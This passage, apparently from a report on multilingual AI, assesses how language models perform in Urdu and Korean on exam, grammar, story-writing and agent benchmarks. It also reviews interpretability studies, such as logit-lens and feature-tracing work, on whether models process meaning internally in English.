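In all these tests, models answer one question at a time, but they now also work as agents, which take many steps on their own to complete a task. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find information on the Korean web. Native speakers wrote and checked 300 questions with answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. One asks for the title of the fourth song on a 2025 album, given that the title has five characters and the lyrics contain the Korean for "it's okay" seven times.

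OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest on the Korean test, with 45.67%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 30%. On BrowseComp, the English test that inspired it, the two models had scored 84.4% and 83.4%. Models from Korean companies scored at most 10.33%, so building a model for Korean did not make up for weaker skills as an agent.

The drop of almost 40 points for GPT-5.5 is too large to blame on language alone. Lee and colleagues allowed each agent ten searches per question, through a single search service, and ran each question once. On a mixed sample of 100 questions, switching to another service lowered the score of Google's Gemma 4 from 29% to 17% but raised that of the Korean model K-EXAONE from 12% to 15%. Doubling the number of searches lowered Gemma 4's score by 1 point and raised K-EXAONE's by 4.

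The questions are also very hard. When four Korean speakers tried 30 of them, with half an hour for each and no AI tools, they solved one. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the same 30. In many of their failures, the agents found relevant Korean pages but then lost track of one of the conditions in the question, a mistake they could equally make in English. Giving the same agents the same questions in English, with the same search tools, would show how much of the gap comes from the language of the questions.

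### What would establish equal performance

To support the claim of equal performance, a developer would have to publish a score for every language its model covers, because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. It would also have to say in advance how small a gap counts as "nearly equal" and use enough questions to detect a larger gap.

Many benchmarks are too small for that. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly in both languages, and each language has n different questions, the measured gap will usually be within this margin of the true one:

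margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scores about 95% in each of two languages, a test with 250 questions per language, the size of MGSM, gives a margin of error of 3.8 points on the gap between them. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 3,650 questions per language. Using translations of the same questions reduces the margin somewhat, because a question that is hard in English is usually hard in Urdu too.

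To measure the gap, a developer would need translated questions that fluent speakers have checked, as well as exams written in each country. Since the exams vary in difficulty, the developer could compare the model's marks with those of the people who sat them. A model that beat 90% of candidates on the Greek medical exam but only 60% on the Persian one would probably be worse in Persian, although the two groups of candidates may also differ in ability. A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can recognise a right answer, so the developer would also need to test it on writing, long conversations and work as an agent. It would have to run these tests on cheaper models such as Haiku as well, at the settings people normally use, since a result for the strongest model at its highest effort does not show how well the cheaper ones perform.

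Anthropic's table meets the first of these conditions for fourteen languages, on one multiple-choice test.

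## What current models get right and wrong in Urdu

The best evidence on Urdu comes from university researchers, who have tested models on Pakistani exam questions, pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and story writing.

### Questions from Pakistani exams

Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *URDUMMLU*, collected 26,431 four-option multiple-choice questions written in Urdu for Pakistani pupils, mainly in grades 9 to 12. The questions cover 26 subjects, from physics to Urdu poetry.

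About half of the questions (13,672) came from exam-practice websites that publish the answers. The rest came from past exam papers without answer keys. The team used Claude Opus 4.7 to extract these questions from images of the pages, then gave each one to two of 17 annotators, who could look facts up online. It kept a question only if both chose the same answer and neither marked it as doubtful or faulty. Of the 17,565 questions from past papers, 14,459 passed. The annotators disagreed about 1,611 of the others and reported a fault, such as two correct options, in 1,247. Removing duplicates left 12,759. The annotators also checked the answers from the websites.

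The team then tested 30 models, asking for an answer without an explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of them when the instructions were in Urdu. "Science" includes mathematics and computer science, and Urdu literature is one of the humanities subjects.

| | All questions | Science | Social sciences | Humanities | Urdu literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.34 | 97.81 | 92.14 | 85.31 | 80.81 |
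| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.68 | 97.09 | 90.10 | 74.38 | 64.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.53 | 97.40 | 89.37 | 74.82 | 67.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.94 | 96.26 | 87.53 | 72.69 | 62.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.42 | 97.57 | 88.95 | 67.32 | 54.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.45 | 91.96 | 77.06 | 59.31 | 47.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.00 | 78.39 | 73.43 | 56.10 | 47.31 |

The top five models got at least 96% of the science questions right, so they can clearly read school-level Urdu. All five scored lower on the humanities, Gemini 3.5 Flash by 12.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 30.

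Much of the drop comes from Urdu literature, which makes up 5,859 of the 11,010 humanities questions and covers classical poetry, its metres and literary history. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have scored about 82% on the humanities instead of 67%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 90% instead of 85%.

The project page for *UrduMMLU*, from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, lists Islamic studies, Urdu grammar and literature as subjects in which knowledge does not carry over from other languages. But the top five models scored between 90.7% and 94.2% in Islamic studies, which doesn't support the claim for that subject. They also did well in Pakistan studies, with 88% to 95%, and scored between 78% and 89% in Urdu grammar.

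This is roughly what you would expect from the amount of text on each subject. People write about Pakistani history in English as well as Urdu, and about Islam in many languages, while most writing about the metres of Urdu poetry is probably in Urdu.

Models also scored low in two other subjects, for reasons that have little to do with Urdu. On current affairs, the best score was 78%, probably because some of the events happened after the models were trained. On psychometrics, which consists of puzzles such as number series and analogies, no model reached 60%. The models were asked to answer without explaining, which may have lowered their scores, since both people and models do better at such puzzles when they can work through the steps.

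### Is the problem Urdu or missing knowledge?

UrduMMLU has no English version, so its scores can't directly show how much worse a model performs in Urdu than in English. Tabassum and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from Urdu-specific content, not from the language of the instructions. They ran every model with instructions in English and in Urdu, and most scores changed by less than one point. The exceptions included GPT-5.4, which gained 3.72 points from Urdu instructions, and one Qwen model, which gained 6.07.

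This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions and answer options were in Urdu both times. A model that read Urdu badly would have had the same trouble with them under either set of instructions.

GPT-5.4 answered 97.4% of the science questions correctly in Urdu, so using Urdu instead of English lowered its science score by at most 2.6 points. That is much less than the 22.6-point gap between its science and humanities scores. The same argument doesn't work for Llama 3.3, because reading the science questions in Urdu could have lowered its score by up to 21.6 points.

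Models most likely do worse on the humanities in Urdu because they have not learned enough about Urdu literature. The humanities are unlikely to be harder for models in every language, since Singh and colleagues found that models did better on the humanities and social sciences in MMLU than on science and medicine.

Knowledge and language are hard to separate in this subject. A question about an eighteenth-century couplet uses vocabulary that physics questions don't, so a model may fail because it doesn't know the poet or because it can't understand the line. Researchers could translate the Pakistan studies questions into English and compare the scores, but a translated question about poetic metre would no longer make much sense. Pakistani pupils' scores on the same questions would also help, because pupils may find literature harder than science too.

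Some of the scores may be too high because half of the questions come from public websites that also publish the answers, so models may have seen some of them in training. One site, Ustad 360, supplied 42% of the final questions, so the results depend heavily on its choice of material. The questions also cover only the Pakistani school system, leaving out Indian Urdu, university subjects and the mix of Urdu and English that many people write in.

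However, the test leaves out the strongest models. The team used Claude Opus 4.7 to read the exam papers but did not test it, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the test. Both would probably do better than Sonnet 4.6.

Small models that anyone can download did much worse. With Urdu instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 43.8%, closer to random guessing (25%) than to GPT-5.4. Alif and Qalb, two models that researchers had trained further on Urdu, scored 32.7% and 35.5%. Alif started from Llama 3.1, so its extra Urdu training seems to have made it worse at this test, although its developers reported that it beat Meta's version at other Urdu tasks.

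Alif and Qalb also failed to give a usable answer to more than 11% of the questions when the instructions were in Urdu. Alif sometimes repeated its instructions, and Qalb sometimes asked what the user meant. Alif still scored only 34.7% with English instructions, when nearly all its answers were usable, so format was not the main problem.

### Choosing the grammatical sentence

Most large models handle Urdu grammar well. Adeeba and colleagues built the 5,696 sentence pairs of UrBLiMP by taking real sentences from a grammatically annotated collection and a larger body of web pages, news and tweets, then changing one thing in each to make it wrong. For example, *behan ji mujh se naraz thin* ("Sister was upset with me") uses the plural verb *thin* to show respect, and the wrong version uses the singular *thi*.

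The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of two pretrained models gave the correct sentence a higher probability, next to the accuracy of native speakers.

| What the pairs test | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining verb forms for habitual and completed actions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plural verbs to show respect | 98.0 | 84.3 | 94.2 |
| Using *ko* after the object where required | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
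| Verb forms in sentences with *ne* | 96.4 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| "To me" instead of "I" with verbs such as "like" | 95.8 | 84.2 | 93.9 |
| Word order | 94.1 | 91.1 | 98.8 |
| Adjectives that match the noun's gender | 94.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Changed word forms before words such as "to" and "in" | 92.8 | 92.8 | 95.5 |
| Participles such as "the opened door" | 92.7 | 85.4 | 95.6 |
| Verbs that match the subject | 87.1 | 94.9 | 95.7 |

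Llama did worst at matching the verb to its subject, where Gemma was close to human accuracy. Gemma did worst at using "to me" with verbs of liking, where Llama was slightly more accurate than people. This suggests that a model can learn each of these rules from text.

Both models were tested in the 2025 version of the study. The version published in July 2026 covers 21 multilingual models, and Adeeba and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for it. When the prompt included guidance on grammar, GPT-4o averaged 97.4%, slightly above the native speakers' average of 96.1%.

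Word order and agreement over long distances remain difficult. In an example from Adeeba and colleagues, the subject, *ustani* ("female teacher"), is the first word and the verb, *soti* ("would sleep"), is the last. The words between them describe the teacher finishing a lesson and sitting down comfortably on a chair. Most of the models, including Llama 3 70B, preferred the version with the wrong gender on the verb, even though, unlike n-gram models, they can use the whole sentence.

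Post-training lowered the scores. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 averaged 88.1% when pretrained and 78.9% after being tuned as an assistant, and the largest version dropped from 92.4% to 86.8%. Adeeba and colleagues suggest that tuning may harm grammar in smaller models. However, the test measures the probability a model assigns to a sentence on its own, while an assistant is tuned to reply to requests, so the score may understate how well it writes Urdu.

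Recognising the better of two sentences is also easier than writing a correct one.

### Errors in Urdu stories

*Multilingual in Name Only?* reports a November 2025 test in which GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 each wrote 31 stories in Urdu. Each prompt gave a title and asked for 2,000 words with a Pakistani setting. Some titles came from famous Urdu stories, others from English stories or fables, and six were invented for the test. A native speaker marked the errors in all 93 stories. Four others independently marked 60 of them, with good agreement (0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

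Four examples show how different the errors were.

Qwen left out the marker *ne* when it wrote *Zarin khamoshi se banduq niche rakh di* ("Zarin quietly put the gun down"). The sentence describes a completed action and has an object, so it should begin with *Zarin ne*. GPT-5.1 made the same mistake. UrBLiMP would not have detected it, because its pairs with *ne* change the verb and never leave out the marker.

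In a DeepSeek story, a character visits relatives on the mother's side and meets a grandmother, whom the model calls *dadi amma*. *Dadi* means the father's mother, while the mother's mother is *nani*. English uses "grandmother" for both, so the researchers suspect that the model was working from an English concept. It may also have lost track of which side of the family the character was visiting.

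A rickshaw driver in a GPT-5.1 story talks about a *gais isteshan* ("gas station"). Pakistanis say *patrol pamp*, from "petrol pump". Both terms come from English, so the model's mistake was to use the American one.

In Ismat Chughtai's famous 1942 Urdu story *Lihaaf* ("The Quilt"), the quilt hides a sexual relationship between women. Given this title, Qwen wrote a story that was simply about a quilt and used the word 35 times.

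The first two examples are clearly errors, and the third is a minor one. The fourth is debatable, because the researchers asked for a story with a given title, not a retelling of Chughtai's, and a new story about a quilt is a reasonable answer. Asking the model what *Lihaaf* is about would have been a better test of whether it knew the original.

### How common the errors were

The annotators marked 316 grammar errors in about 152,000 words, about two per thousand. That is few enough for a reader to follow the stories easily, but too many for a newspaper or a school textbook. They also marked 108 spelling errors and 140 places where a model had run two words together.

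The "context mismatch" category, for sentences that contradict the rest of the story or the real world, had only 50 cases. Kinship mistakes were the most common kind. Other cases included a chandelier inside a bus and a mother who had no children but whose son went to school. The category for Western objects and institutions in Pakistani settings had just eight cases, five from DeepSeek and three from GPT.

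Models also inserted 86 words from other scripts across 24 of the stories, and DeepSeek wrote 61 of them. Most were English words in Latin letters, but in one case DeepSeek used the Chinese word for "serious" in an Urdu sentence. The word had the right meaning, but few Urdu readers could have read it. DeepSeek's characters also sometimes switched to Punjabi, which is natural for many Pakistanis but not what the prompt asked for.

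Some of the paper's figures and examples need caution. Its table gives the three models 41, 92 and 39 agreement errors and exactly the same numbers of "semantic anomalies" (grammatical sentences that make no sense), which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The total of 1,675 errors also includes 623 dashes, which are more a habit of English prose than an error.

One of the kinship examples also seems to be wrong. The paper faults Qwen for a letter in which a man calls his sister's son *bhanja*, but that is the correct word. GPT-5.1 put yellow wallpaper in a Punjabi village, which the paper describes as a Western detail, but the researchers had given the models the title "The Yellow Wallpaper", so GPT-5.1 was probably just following instructions.

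### What proofreading could fix

The researchers also tested whether another model could correct the errors. They gave 15 of the stories to GPT-5.5 and asked it to find nonsensical sentences and mistakes in grammar, agreement, spelling and spacing, changing as little as possible. Its corrections matched about 90% of the grammar, agreement, spelling and spacing errors that people had marked. It also corrected a few kinship terms, such as *khala* (mother's sister) where the story needed *phuphi* (father's sister).

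It did not correct the gas station, a Muslim character's cremation or a full moon on Eid, which begins with the sighting of a new moon. It also missed characters whose gender changed during a story and DeepSeek's switches to Punjabi.

The researchers conclude that a proofreading pass cannot supply the cultural knowledge that these corrections require, but their experiment shows something narrower, because the instructions did not mention cultural errors and told GPT-5.5 to make minimal changes to individual sentences. A model asked to check whether a story was believable in Pakistan might well have flagged the cremation. With current models, a second pass will remove most of the grammar mistakes from Urdu text, but a person who knows the setting should still read it.

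### Counting how often a story repeats its title

The researchers suspected that models repeat a title when they don't know the story it comes from, and devised a measure to test this:

title repetition rate = 100 × (number of times the exact title appears) / (number of words in the story)

On average, the title appeared 0.06 times per 100 words for fables, 0.30 for the invented titles, 0.45 for English stories and 0.58 for Urdu ones. For *Lihaaf*, Qwen's rate was 2.79, compared with 0.52 in Chughtai's original. Saadat Hasan Manto's *Thanda Gosht* ("Cold Meat"), about the violence of the 1947 partition of India, had a rate of 0.04, compared with 0.57 for DeepSeek's story with the same title.

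The researchers think the ranking reflects the models' training data. They think the data covered the fables well, gave a rough idea of what the English stories are about, and included very little of the Urdu ones, so for those the models could use only the words of the title.

If this explanation were right, the invented titles should have had the highest rate, because they have no source that a model could have read, but their rate was about half that of the Urdu stories. A simpler explanation is that the measure depends on the kind of title. Words such as "quilt" and "overcoat" name objects that a story about them has to mention often, while a writer would use a phrase like "Evening in Swat", one of the invented titles, once or twice. The highest average, 2.35, was for "The Letter", a title by the Russian writer Anton Chekhov.

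A separate check better supports the view that models have learned little Urdu literature. For twelve titles, the researchers had GPT models compare the generated stories with the originals, and counted a story as a faithful retelling if its plot, characters and message were close enough to the source. GPT-5.1 faithfully retold three of the four fables. None of the three models faithfully retold any of the five Urdu stories. Even this evidence is indirect, since a model may have learned a story and still write a new one.

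### The English control

To find out which of these patterns were specific to Urdu, the researchers had the same models write 21 stories in English, using seven of the English titles. The Urdu stories repeated their titles about four times as often (an average rate of 0.41 compared with 0.10). They were also more cheerful. GPT-5.4 listed the relationships between the characters and classed each as positive, negative or neutral. Of those that weren't neutral, 81% were positive in Urdu and 64% in English. The English stories were about twice as likely to be faithful retellings (38% compared with 19%).

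The comparison is unfair because the English figures come from seven titles, while the Urdu figures are averages over a wider mix that includes Urdu stories and fables. Some of the difference may therefore come from the titles rather than the languages. The researchers point this out for one result, the ratio of male to female main characters, which was 3.7 to 1 in Urdu and 0.4 to 1 in English. Several of the English titles come from stories about women.

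The researchers also did not mark grammar or spelling errors in the English control stories, so the study lacks the most important comparison, which is how many more mistakes the models make in Urdu than in English. GPT-5.1 probably makes fewer than two grammar errors per thousand words in English, but the study did not test this.

The sample is also small, covering one language and three models that are now a year old. The researchers tried to include Llama with 70 billion parameters, but it began to repeat itself after about 500 words. But they regenerated five of the stories twice with each model and found the same kinds of errors, so the results did not come from one unlucky run.

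### How the gap with English has changed

Older studies compared English and Urdu more directly. *Crossing Language Boundaries* (Kazi, Rahim and Khoja, 2025) tested GPT-4 on reading comprehension by having it find answers to questions in a passage. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, was 89.1 in English and 76.4 in Urdu.

Part of this 12.7-point gap probably came from differences between the tests. The English questions were from SQuAD2.0, a standard set that includes questions the passage does not answer. The Urdu questions were from UQuAD1.0, which Kazi and Khoja (2021) made by combining machine translations of an English set with new questions based on Wikipedia and Urdu schoolbooks. Translation causes particular trouble in this kind of test because the correct answer is an exact stretch of the passage, and the translated answer may no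 longer match the translated passage. Kazi and colleagues name such mismatches as one of the main difficulties.

In *Benchmarking the Performance of Pre-trained LLMs across Urdu NLP Tasks*, Tahir, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared seven general models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, with the best systems built for a single Urdu task. The specialised systems did better on most of the 17 tasks tested. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-3.5 on several tasks, which Tahir and colleagues attribute to its training on more varied languages.

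No study has repeated these tests with the latest models, but UrduMMLU includes models from different years. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, scored 78% on its science questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, scored 98%. They scored 56% and 67% on the humanities, and 47% and 55% on Urdu literature. DeepSeek's model is about twice as large, so size may explain some of the improvement. Science scores rose much more than literature scores and have little room left to rise.

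The gap has not closed everywhere. On *U-MIRAGE*, a set of medical questions, accuracy was 6% to 10% lower in Urdu than in English. Models also did better with Urdu in Latin letters (Roman Urdu) than in the standard script, whereas they translated idioms worse from Roman Urdu. One possible reason is that medical Urdu borrows many English words, and Latin letters bring them closer to the spellings a model has seen most often. Idioms made up of ordinary Urdu words would not benefit in this way.

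*UrduBench* (2026) also lets researchers give a model the same question in English and Urdu. It contains Urdu translations, checked by people, of four English tests covering school arithmetic, harder mathematics, science and common sense. The table lists the comparisons with English that each of these tests allows.

| Test | Task | Comparison with English |
|---|---|---|
| Tabassum and colleagues | School exam questions | None |
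| Adeeba and colleagues | Choosing the grammatical sentence | None (a similar English test covers other constructions) |
| *Multilingual in Name Only?* | Writing stories | 21 stories, on a narrower set of titles and without error counts |
| Kazi and colleagues | Finding answers in a passage | Yes, but with different questions |
| U-MIRAGE | Medical questions | Yes |
| *UrduBench* | Mathematics, science and common sense | Yes, with the same questions |

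The best current models are strong in Urdu at school science, Pakistan studies, Islamic studies and most points of grammar. They are weak at Urdu literature, and the models in the story study were unreliable about kinship and about a character's gender over a long text. Most tests that allow a comparison with English cover skills that matter equally in both languages, such as mathematics and medicine. The size of the gap between Urdu and English is least certain in literature, where models seem to do worst, because a question about Urdu poetry has no real English equivalent. None of these studies compares the models with a good Urdu teacher, which would be a more useful comparison for a pupil in Karachi.

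## Whether models work in English internally

The best models answer Pakistani school science questions almost perfectly in Urdu, although they probably learned most of their science from English text. There are two main explanations for this. A model might translate the Urdu question into English, work out the answer in English and translate it back. Or it might store meanings in a form not tied to any language, as the shared-representation claim holds, and use Urdu only for reading and writing. To tell these apart, researchers examine the model's internal processing between input and output.

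### Reading the middle layers

A large language model is a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and every layer adds an adjustment to it:

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ

Here hⱼ is the hidden state after layer j, and the adjustment fⱼ depends on this token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token t a score, s, and the scores become probabilities:

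P(t) = e^s(t) / (sum of e^s over all tokens)

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step early. The hidden state has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can take it from a middle layer and see which word the model would write if it stopped there.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens on a translation exercise. Their prompt listed four French words, each with its Chinese translation, and then gave the French word *fleur* ("flower") with a blank for the Chinese. Llama 2 correctly wrote 花. In the middle layers, the lens showed "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

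Suppose there are only two candidate words, and a middle layer gives "flower" a score of 5 and 花 a score of 2. The probability of "flower" is then e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²), or 95%. If the later layers change the scores to 2 and 6, the probability of 花 is 98%, and the model writes 花.

### Llama 2's detour

Wendler and colleagues chose Llama 2 because its training text was overwhelmingly English, with only 0.13% in Chinese. They tested it on 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so that they could directly compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English words. The model had to translate words into Chinese from French, German or Russian, repeat a Chinese word, or fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence.

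The largest version, which has 80 layers, went through three phases when translating into Chinese. In layers 1 to 40, the lens showed nothing meaningful. In layers 41 to 70, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. The smaller versions followed the same pattern, as did the tests in French, German and Russian.

The exception was repeating a Chinese word, where the probability of the Chinese version rose alongside that of the English one. The researchers suspect tokenization is the reason. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones, and the detour through English seemed shorter when a language had tokens of its own. If that is right, a tokenizer that splits Urdu words into fragments may push a model further towards English.

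The researchers concluded that Llama 2 works in concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, not that it translates everything into English. They measured how closely the hidden state lined up with the vocabulary as a whole, relative to how closely a typical token does. The figure stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of the hidden state therefore held information that the logit lens cannot turn into words, such as the context and perhaps the language to answer in.

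### From single words to sentences

One-word answers are a narrow test. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they checked whether the lens showed its English equivalent in an earlier layer. The table gives the results for Mandarin and the number of languages each model was trained on.

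| Model | Training languages | Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

The more languages a model was trained on, the less often its words passed through English. Four models are too few to prove the link, and they differ in size. Only Aya's listed training languages include Mandarin, which may explain its low figure.

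The detour through English mostly affected words that carry meaning. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English, but did not show English equivalents of the French words for "the" and "of the". Some matches are ambiguous in European languages, because a word like "water" is spelled the same in English and Dutch. Mandarin avoids this problem because it uses a different script.

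An English word in a middle layer might still be a by-product that has no effect on the answer. To check this, Schut and colleagues changed the hidden states directly, a technique known as steering. They subtracted the hidden state for one idea from that for its opposite, such as "hate" from "love", and added the difference to the model's hidden states as it wrote, which nudges the text towards love. They counted a trial as a success if the target word appeared and the text stayed coherent.

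Differences calculated from English sentences generally steered the models better than those calculated from sentences in the output language, so English does influence the output. This does not prove that the models normally go through English, since they may have a sharper representation of a concept in the language they handle best.

### Concepts common to several languages

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, provides evidence for shared meanings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to an answer.

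Researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each case, features for smallness and for opposites combined to activate a feature for largeness, while separate features tracked the language. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions.

They then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

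To see whether this holds more widely, they compared the features that were active on paragraphs and their translations. For example, if an English paragraph activates 100 features, its French translation activates 100, and 50 are common to both, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 33%. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and high in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which use different scripts.

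The researchers estimate that their tracing method satisfactorily explains about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish are successful cases.

In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 20 open models from different years. They switched off small parts of each network, which they call neurons, and recorded which ones mattered for English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. Some mattered for all six languages and others for only one. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of the network.

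In the oldest models, such as the first Llama, switching off the shared neurons did about as much damage as switching off the neurons for a single language. In newer models, such as Qwen2.5, switching off the shared neurons did far more damage. Within a model family, later versions had a higher ratio of shared to single-language neurons, and that ratio had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on multilingual tests. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of abstract thought that no longer depends on any language.

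The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because its result fits translation through English as well as it fits abstract thought. If a model translated everything into English first, the neurons that process English would matter in all six languages, and the test would count them as shared.

### How both findings can be true

The logit lens always maps a hidden state to a word in the vocabulary, whatever the state contains. Suppose the state for the concept of a flower gives a score of 5 to "flower", 4 to *fleur* and 3 to 花. The state raises the scores of all three words, so it is hardly specific to English. But the lens shows "flower", because that word has a probability of 67% among the three.

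So a model can have concepts that are shared across languages but lie closer to English. Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku in much the same way. Its largeness feature connects more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. The model writes in English by default, and other languages rely more on extra features that select the language.

The interventions on Haiku alone can't show whether the model works in English, because features taken from an English prompt would also work in Chinese if it did. The strongest evidence that shared concepts don't need English comes from models that never learned it. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and one model on equal parts French,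 German, Arabic and Chinese.

They scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (active equally often in all of them). In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, so the shared features in the middle layers seem to come from learning several languages in one network.

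These models have only about 178 million parameters. Harrasse and colleagues did not see the pattern in models with only four layers, but they did find it in a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. Their work also suggests why shared concepts do not give equal performance across languages. Even a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language often split Arabic words into fragments, and the first layers had to use their capacity to put the words back together.

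### Models with another main language

If models favour English internally only because it dominates their training text, a different dominant language should replace it. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, applied the logit lens to three models of similar size. When translating from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1 showed English in most layers, while Chinese-LLaMA-2, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Chinese, showed Chinese in most layers.

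The small version of Aya 23, which Cohere trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed several languages internally at once, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target language. The more balanced mix reduced English's lead, but English was still the strongest.

The example is not ideal because the answer was also in Chinese, and across 54 translation tasks, the target language affected the middle layers of all three models more than the source language did. But Llama's middle layers showed mostly English even when the target was Chinese, so the further training on Chinese seems to have made a difference.

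A 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, found both English and Japanese in the middle layers of models adapted to Japanese through heavy training on Japanese text.

None of these experiments on internal layers included Urdu, though Trinley and colleagues included Hindi. Outside researchers can't use the logit lens on closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, because it requires access to the model's parameters.

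### Agents that translate first

Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) studied behaviour, which is easier to observe than hidden states. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, they tested whether an AI agent takes the same steps when it gets the same task in another language. They ran eight models on 5,776 tasks in 41 languages, including Urdu, for a total of 2.38 million runs.

Each agent could use five tools: Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish. At each step it wrote a thought and then named a tool. The researchers compared the resulting sequences of tools with this formula:

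S = 2M / (length of A + length of B)

M is the number of matching steps. If an agent handles a task in English with Search and Finish, and in Urdu with Translate, Search and Finish, then M is 2 and S is 4/5, or 0.8.

An agent does not always repeat its own steps, even in the same language, so the researchers ran every task twice per language. They divided the average agreement between languages by the average agreement within one language and called the result retention. A retention of 100% would mean that changing the language made no more difference than running the task again.

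The table shows the results for four of the models when they always chose the most probable token. The last column gives retention with moderate random sampling.

| Model | Agreement, same language | Agreement, different languages | Retention | Retention with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 | 0.68 | 73% | 83% |
| Sarvam-M | 0.86 | 0.62 | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 73% | 79% |
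| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.90 | 0.64 | 71% | 86% |

(The retention figures weight the tasks differently from the agreement figures, so dividing one column by the other gives slightly different results.)

The figures are higher with sampling because random choices made the models less consistent within a language, which shrank the number the researchers divided by, not because the models became more consistent between languages. Without sampling, four quite different models kept 71 to 73% of their within-language consistency when the language changed.

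That sounds like most of it, but the figure includes a lot of agreement by chance. With only five tools and short sequences, two runs on unrelated tasks often look alike. The researchers measured this by shuffling the sequences between tasks, and found an average agreement of about 0.56. Averaged over the four models, agreement was 0.837 within a language and 0.606 between languages. Subtracting chance from both gives:

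(0.606 − 0.56) / (0.837 − 0.56) = 0.17

Only about a sixth of a model's agreement beyond chance remains when the language changes (the paper gives a range of 15 to 18%). This figure is more informative, and it makes the effect of language look much larger. It also weakens the claim that the four models converge on the same value, since a three-point spread is small relative to 72% but not to 17%.

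Two smaller models did not fit the pattern. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters kept 63%, and Qwen3 with 8 billion kept 80%. Correcting for chance reversed their order, so the uncorrected figures are a poor way to rank models.

### What happened without the translation tool

The agents translated into English and planned in English. Translate was their most used tool on all five task sets taken from existing benchmarks, and they wrote their thoughts almost entirely in Latin script, even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil.

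Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether beginning with Translate mattered by removing the tool from the four models in the table. Raw agreement between languages rose, but sequences without a translation step are shorter, and short sequences match more easily. After adjusting for length, agreement fell on four of the six sets of tasks for Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama 4, and on one of the six for Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M had begun with Translate on only 43% of the non-English tasks, about half as often as the others, so removing the tool affected it less.

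This is moderate evidence that English is a common starting point from which the later steps become more alike. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, only Gemma's drop persisted under both length adjustments.

The researchers also tried the opposite, requiring agents to translate first. They predicted that this would help most where a model had been translating least. The number of sets on which agreement rose followed the predicted order, with five of six for Sarvam-M and Gemma, three for Llama 4 and two for Qwen3, but the size of the improvement did not.

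In another test, the researchers told Gemma and Sarvam-M to write their thoughts in the language of the task. For tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma did so 0.79% of the time and Sarvam-M 0.08%.

However, the set-up encouraged English. The instructions were in English for all 41 languages, required the agent to use tools, and described Translate as translating text to English. An agent with Urdu instructions and no such tool might behave differently. The tools were also simulated. The software recorded the name of each tool but never ran it, so no agent received a search result or a translation. With real tools, a bad translation could mislead an agent, or a good search result could make its behaviour in two languages similar again.

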